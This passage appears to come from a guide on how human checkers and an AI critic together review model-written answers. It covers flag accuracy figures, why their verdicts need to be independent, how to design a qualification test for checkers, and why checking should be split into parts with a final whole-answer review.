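| Who flagged the answer | Real errors | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
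|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and critic | 96 | 10 | 91% |
| Checker only | 64 | 480 | 12% |
| Critic only | 24 | 186 | 11% |
| Neither | 16 missed | – | – |

The critic reduces the number of missed errors from 40 to 16, but it adds 186 false alarms, and the expert has 860 answers to review instead of 650. The expert can begin with the 106 answers flagged by both, which contain about half of all the errors.

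These gains depend on the two verdicts being independent. If the critic is the model that wrote the answers, it will probably miss many of its own mistakes. If the checker sees the critic's objections first, she may accept bad ones because they sound plausible, or stop reading closely where the critic found nothing. In the extreme case, she looks only at the answers the critic objected to and catches at most 120 errors, fewer than the 160 she would have caught alone. It is safer for her to give her own verdict first, as with experts who review the crowd's answers.

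Checking a long answer before reading the critic's objections may be too slow, and the client may want the worker to read them as she checks. The qualification test should then include objections. Some should be correct, some should be persuasive but wrong, and some of the planted errors should have no objection. Each candidate can take half the test with objections and half without, in random order. If she catches more errors with them but also rejects many more good answers, the client can weigh the extra errors caught against the good answers rejected. If she misses most of the errors that the critic missed, she adds little to the software's checking.

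Checking is also more manageable when it is divided into parts. Zhai and colleagues judged the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately, using a list of 19 kinds of defect. A client can then send each part to someone who understands it, and a checker who suspects something is wrong can more easily find where.

But correct parts can still produce a wrong answer. In the problem about the three factors, checkers who each saw only the calculation of 48, 16 or 128 would rightly approve it. The model made its mistake in how it used those results. One person therefore has to reread the question at the end and check that the final answer addresses it. The client should test that person on whole answers, even if everyone else sees only parts.
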